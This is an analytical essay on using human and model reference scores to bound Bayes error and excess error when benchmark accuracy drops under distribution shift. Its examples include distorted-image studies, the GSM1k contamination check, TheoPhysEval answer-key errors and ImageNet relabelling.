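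The model's score and the estimated Bayes error must be based on the same kind of label. One way to ensure this is to score the model against the new annotators' labels instead of the official ones. Inoshita splits each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the Bayes error and the other to score the model. This can help detect an estimate that is too high, because the model's error may fall below it. The other way is to keep the official labels and apply isotonic calibration on each test set separately, since people may be underconfident on one set but not the other.

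Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 15 points. A method that tends to underestimate the Bayes error gives 5% on the original test set and 11% on the shifted one, and a method that tends to overestimate it gives 8% and 16%. The Bayes error rises by 6 points under the first method and 8 under the second, so excess error grows by 9 or 7 points. The most the Bayes error could have risen is 11 points, from the low estimate for the original set to the high estimate for the shifted set, so excess error grew by at least 4 points. These figures don't rely on the human skill assumption, but they do assume that the true Bayes error lies between the two estimates.

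Ishida and colleagues compared estimates across years for decisions to accept or reject papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. A similar comparison for CIFAR-10 could use CIFAR-10H, which already covers the original test set. Collecting 50 labels for each of the 2,000 new images would add about 100,000 labels, a fifth of the number in CIFAR-10H.

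## When people also do worse, and when models do better than people

People scored above 90% on the Amazon reviews and on ImageNetV2, so a harder task could explain little of the models' drops. On blurred, noisy or faded photographs, people lose accuracy too, and some models now do better than people. Human accuracy is then much less useful for explaining a model's drop, although another predictor can sometimes replace the person.

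### People and models on distorted photographs

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each used a single kind of alteration, such as sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve included blur, noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation, many of them at several strengths. People sat in a darkened room and saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask to interrupt further visual processing. They then chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. The researchers wanted to compare models, most of which process an image in a single pass, with the first rapid stage of human vision.

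Over all 17 sets, people averaged between 71% and 73%. The best model, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and averaged 83%, while a standard ResNet-50 averaged 56%. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, but people did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. These averages leave out conditions in which people scored below 20%, where a model's accuracy is most likely to reveal that it uses information people can't.

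In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human answers separately for each type and strength of distortion. People did significantly worse than on undistorted photographs in 58 of 65 conditions, but still did significantly better than the 6.25% expected from guessing in 54. Only four people took part in each condition, so small drops may have gone undetected in the seven conditions without a significant drop.

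To compare different distortions, Xu and colleagues converted accuracies to logits and defined

shift for people = (average on distorted images − average on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

Suppose people average a logit of 2.9 on undistorted photographs (about 95% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers the average to 1.4 (about 80%) then gets a value of −3. The researchers sorted the conditions into four groups by this measure, and in the most extreme group people were at chance. The human scores show only that people couldn't recognise the objects in these images after seeing them for a fifth of a second, though the researchers describe the images as lacking enough information for recognition.

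Suppose a distortion lowers a model's score from 95% to 60% and people's from 95% to 50%. Even under the human skill assumption, the model's excess error hasn't necessarily grown, because the best possible score on the distorted images could be anywhere from 60%, the model's own score, to 100%.

### What a distortion leaves in the image

Turning a photograph on its side is reversible, like the fixed shuffling of pixels described earlier, so any accuracy that people or models lose is added excess error. The same reasoning applies to false colours, as long as each original colour has its own replacement. A 90-degree turn still caused a 50% drop in accuracy for one group of models that Geirhos and colleagues tested, and people did worse on the rotated set than the best models.

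Lowering an image's contrast removes some information, but often less than the drop in people's accuracy suggests. An image with 256 brightness levels keeps about 13 at 5% contrast, and a program can stretch these back over the full range. At 1% contrast, only two or three levels remain, so much of the detail is permanently lost.

Random noise also destroys information, since nobody can work out exactly what was added to each pixel. The best possible score may therefore fall, but it stays above the human score, because the best models also beat people on the noisy photographs.

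The short viewing time makes the human scores an even weaker guide. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues showed people photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Accuracy on difficult photographs fell steeply at short viewing times, but people were nearly 100% accurate in a laboratory test with 10 seconds of viewing. The photographs contained the same information at every viewing time, so the lower scores came entirely from the viewing conditions.

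If a distortion had made certain images unrecognisable, people and models should both fail on those images. But on the 12 sets where models did better, people's mistakes overlapped much more with other people's than with the models'. This suggests that many of the images people missed were still recognisable, although it doesn't show what the best possible score would be.

### People have no training set

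Xu and colleagues point out that it is unclear which images count as shifted for people, because people have no equivalent of a model's training data. Both test sets may be equally familiar or unfamiliar to them.

People are plausibly about equally familiar with different sets of ordinary photographs. Mayo and colleagues took half of their images from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set of pictures that people took of objects in their own homes. Models are much less accurate on ObjectNet, but the two sets had very similar distributions of difficulty for people, measured by how often people failed to recognise an image across the viewing times. The researchers cropped each photograph around its object, so the comparison leaves out any difficulty that clutter adds.

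People have experience with fog and dim light, but hardly anyone has practised on photographs with scrambled frequencies. The participants in the 2021 study completed 320 practice trials, all with undistorted images. They were probably closer to the best possible score on ordinary photographs than on distorted ones. This is the direction the human skill assumption requires, but it also means that their drop in accuracy may greatly overstate how much harder the task became.

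Xu and colleagues' measure can't separate lost information in an image from mere unfamiliarity, because it defines a shift for people by how much accuracy they lose. Giving people practice on distorted images, with feedback, would help separate the two. If they improved, part of their original drop must have come from inexperience. If they didn't, the cause would still be uncertain, because people may be unable to use some of the information in an image however long they practise.

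Models benefit from familiarity too. Three models in Geirhos and colleagues' study did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast photographs. They had trained on images with altered colours and added blur, and ordinary models did just as well after training with the same alterations. The group also notes that CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than the other models had.

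### Specialist knowledge

In specialist fields, a person's training can matter almost as much as a model's. A pathologist who learned on one hospital's tissue slides may do worse on slides that another hospital stained differently, even if the new slides contain as much information. If the pathologist had trained at the second hospital, familiarity with its staining could keep their scores up even if the new slides were harder. A fair comparison would include experts from both hospitals.

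While relabelling ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes evolved separately but look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators, who were not snake experts, confirmed the species with a reverse image search that led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

If a new test set contained many such photographs, non-experts might fall to 50% by guessing between the two species. An expert might still identify nearly all of them from the pattern of the scales, or might find some of them impossible. The non-experts' score doesn't show which is true, and neither do the annotators' correct answers, because the annotators relied on information from outside the photograph.

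Adding more people of the same kind helps little here. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for closely related categories, one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled only 625 of ImageNet's thousand classes, mainly because they left out animals that require extensive specialist knowledge to identify. A human score based on those classes would cover only part of the task.

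### Another predictor in the person's place

Once a model scores higher than people, their score no longer shows that the model can improve. Any other predictor can take their place, however. Let r and r′ be the scores of any reference predictor on the original and shifted test sets. The best possible score on the shifted set is at least r′, so for a weaker model with scores m and m′,

growth in excess error ≥ (m − m′) − (1 − r′)

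On the distorted photographs, people scored 15 points higher than ResNet-50 on average, so the best possible score is at least 15 points above ResNet-50's. Noisy Student averaged 27 points higher than ResNet-50, which raises that minimum gap to 27 points.

The same calculation can measure how far people fall below the best possible score when a model is more accurate than they are. In Kang and colleagues' study of questions about images, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, while people scored 81.0% under their best viewing condition. People were therefore at least 12.5 points below the best possible score.

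*AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for newer models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, folding problems and counting tasks. Much like people, the models had no training on these puzzles.

| Model | Original test set | Shifted test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 |

With GPT-6 Astra as the reference, the best possible score on the shifted puzzles is at least 80.6%, so it can have fallen by at most 19.4 points. At least 3.2 points of Claude Opus 5.5's drop therefore come from an increase in its excess error. Gemini 4 Argon's smaller drop could still come entirely from a harder task. We can't tell from these scores alone why GPT-6 Astra's own score dropped.

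A stronger conclusion requires the equivalent of the human skill assumption, that the reference predictor is no closer to the best possible score on the shifted test set than on the original one. Then

growth in excess error ≥ (m − m′) − (r − r′)

This raises the minimum to 10.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.6 for Gemini 4 Argon, before allowing for sampling error. The assumption is often easier to defend for a model than for a person, because researchers may know what data the model was trained on. A model trained only on the original source is likely to be closer to the best possible score on the original test set than on the shifted one. A model trained on huge amounts of web data is a less certain choice, since it may have seen more material like the shifted set. If it has seen the test answers, its score isn't a valid lower bound.

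As with the ImageNet labelers, picking the highest of many scores tends to exaggerate the bound. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the reference model on half of the shifted items and taking the bound from its score on the other half.

A panel of people can also serve as the reference predictor. If three people each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

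0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

The panel therefore gives a lower bound almost 10 points higher than one person does, provided that none of its members' votes were used to make the answer key. The gain disappears if all three members make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that people who misidentified mildly distorted images often chose the same wrong category, but did so less often when the distortion was severe. So a panel might help more with severe distortions, as long as its members still recognise something.

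An item shouldn't count as solvable just because some person or model got it right. Suppose a set of blurred photographs all look identical, but half show huskies and half show wolves. If one predictor always answers "husky" and another always answers "wolf", one of them is right on every photograph, but each scores only 50%. Combining them gives a valid lower bound on achievable accuracy only if there is a rule for choosing between their answers without seeing the answer key.

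The same caution applies to the questions that only people miss. Each of the 20 models in Kang and colleagues' study correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. But each question had two options, so random guessing would get about half of the questions that most people missed right. A model's score over all the questions is a fairer measure of what it adds.

### Checking whether new questions are more demanding

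In some tasks, such as arithmetic, the answer follows from the question. The best possible score is then 100%, apart from unclear questions and mistakes in the answer key, even if nobody has solved some of the questions yet. A correct solution that others can check proves that a question is solvable, whether it came from a person, a model or a long computation. A computation adds no new information about the item, unlike the annotators' search for the snake.

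A drop on such questions can't come from a higher Bayes error unless the new set has more faulty items. But the new questions may need more steps or greater skill, so a model can do worse on them without being worse at the kind of problem the old test measured. People are useful here for a different purpose, checking that the new test is no more demanding than the old one.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used people in this way in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They suspected that language models had seen problems from GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, during training, so they had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers followed examples from GSM8k and aimed for the same number of solution steps. The researchers then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers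 matched too.

Two tests with people compared GSM8k and GSM1k. In the first, 19 annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem at a time and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing would give 20%. Chance could easily produce that difference. In the second, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and were rewarded according to how many they solved. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.

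The second test is not very precise. The standard deviations between annotators were 0.93 and 1.11, so if the two sets of results were independent, the difference of 0.29 problems would be uncertain by about 0.8. People could be about 12% slower on GSM1k. The annotators also solved only about 60 problems from each set, and speed isn't the same as accuracy. If the same people worked on GSM1k second, practice may have helped them.

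The researchers' check of the new problems may also have made GSM1k easier. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed. The check removed faulty problems, but probably also some sound ones that people find difficult.

On GSM1k, the worst models scored about 8 points lower than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of the old test. Even so, Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

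The models without a drop support the human results, because they should have lost accuracy too if GSM1k were much harder than GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues found models with little or no drop throughout the range of accuracy, including some with GSM8k scores similar to those of models that did drop. This range matters because a very strong model may be so far above the level of both tests that a small increase in difficulty hardly affects it. For comparing the difficulty of the two tests, these models provide better evidence than people solving about 60 problems.

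Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which can't have memorised the old problems because their training data predate GSM8k. The models' accuracy differed little between the sets. But early models like these solve few such problems, so their accuracy couldn't have dropped much.

### Models that find errors in the answer key

For the hardest questions, it may be impractical to measure how well people do. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical problem, but they doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. The contributors' own solutions served as the answer key.

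GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web access and 46 without it. At first, the researchers thought several more of its answers were wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected answer matched the model's.

If the experts' own solutions had been the answer key, the experts would have scored 100% by definition, and any model that avoided their errors would have lost points. For example, if three of the 50 reference answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score 94%.

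The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed was to find the differential equation that produced a given curve. The person who wrote the problem started from the equation, so they knew more than anyone who sees only the curve and the instructions. The solution also depends on a loose reading of the wording. If the question doesn't determine a single answer, the best possible score may be below 100%, and the model's 98% may be closer to it than it appears.

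Unclear wording affected other problems too. After the final tests, the researchers found that two of them did not fully specify the conventions for the answer, so they accepted each convention the models had used, much as multi-label accuracy accepts any valid label for a photograph.

Errors in a test's answer key can also change how far one model seems to be behind another. Kisel and colleagues scored 13 models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs, using both the old labels and their own corrected labels. The language model GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with the corrected labels, while EVA-02, a strong image classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from more lenient scoring, which accepted any valid label and, for the 4.3% of photographs that showed none of the classes, any answer.

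But the new labels also removed an advantage EVA-02 had from learning the old ones. On 1,894 photographs whose single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o scored 38% and EVA-02 scored 27%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the same labelling mistakes from its training data.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong and say that ImageNetV2 has a similar error rate. Similar error rates would distort a model's absolute scores more than its drop between the two test sets. They could still distort the drop if the model has learned the mistakes in the original labels but can't predict those in the new ones.

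Reviewing only the answers on which a model disagrees with the key can also bias the model's score. The review can raise the score but never lower it, because reviewers miss the mistakes that the model shares with the key. This matters little for long numerical answers in physics, which are unlikely to match by accident. For photographs, where people and models may easily confuse the same two species, reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers that match.

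### Requirements for a human baseline

Published human scores often come with too little information to judge them. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

How human accuracy is measured can decide the result. The published human score on V*, a benchmark of small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% under their best viewing condition, using a sample of the questions and two answer options. If the published score came from people who saw only what the models receive, it is more useful because it sets a higher minimum for the best possible score.

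Who should be tested depends on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a comparison between AI systems and people in general. A few skilled, well-trained people are more useful for finding a lower bound on the best possible score, because the average of a representative sample may be far below what an expert can achieve.

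Participants also need a reason to try hard. Geirhos and colleagues paid 10 euros an hour plus a bonus of up to 15 euros for accuracy. Mayo and colleagues paid online workers more than 10 dollars an hour, but with 10 seconds of viewing, their accuracy was about 10 points lower than laboratory participants', probably because they were more distracted. Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks and excluded participants who failed more than two. If participants lost concentration on only one test set, that set would seem harder than it is, which is another reason to mix the sets together.

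A human baseline should have a margin of error that covers both the choice of people and the choice of items. When k people answer the same n items, the variance of their average score is roughly

s_p² / k + s_i² / n

Here s_p is the standard deviation of accuracy between people, and s_i is the standard deviation of difficulty between items. The formula leaves out random variation in individual answers. Suppose s_p is 4 points and s_i is 30. With four people and 100 items, the average is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Testing 16 people on the same 100 items reduces this only to about 6 points, while testing four people on 1,000 items reduces it to about 4.

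If the same people take both tests, differences in their general skill largely cancel out when researchers calculate the drop in accuracy. Uncertainty from the items remains because the two tests contain different items. Adding items therefore usually improves a comparison between an original and a shifted test set more than adding people does.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks them to report statistics on the human scores and describe any differences between the tests that people and models took. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and to give another point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.
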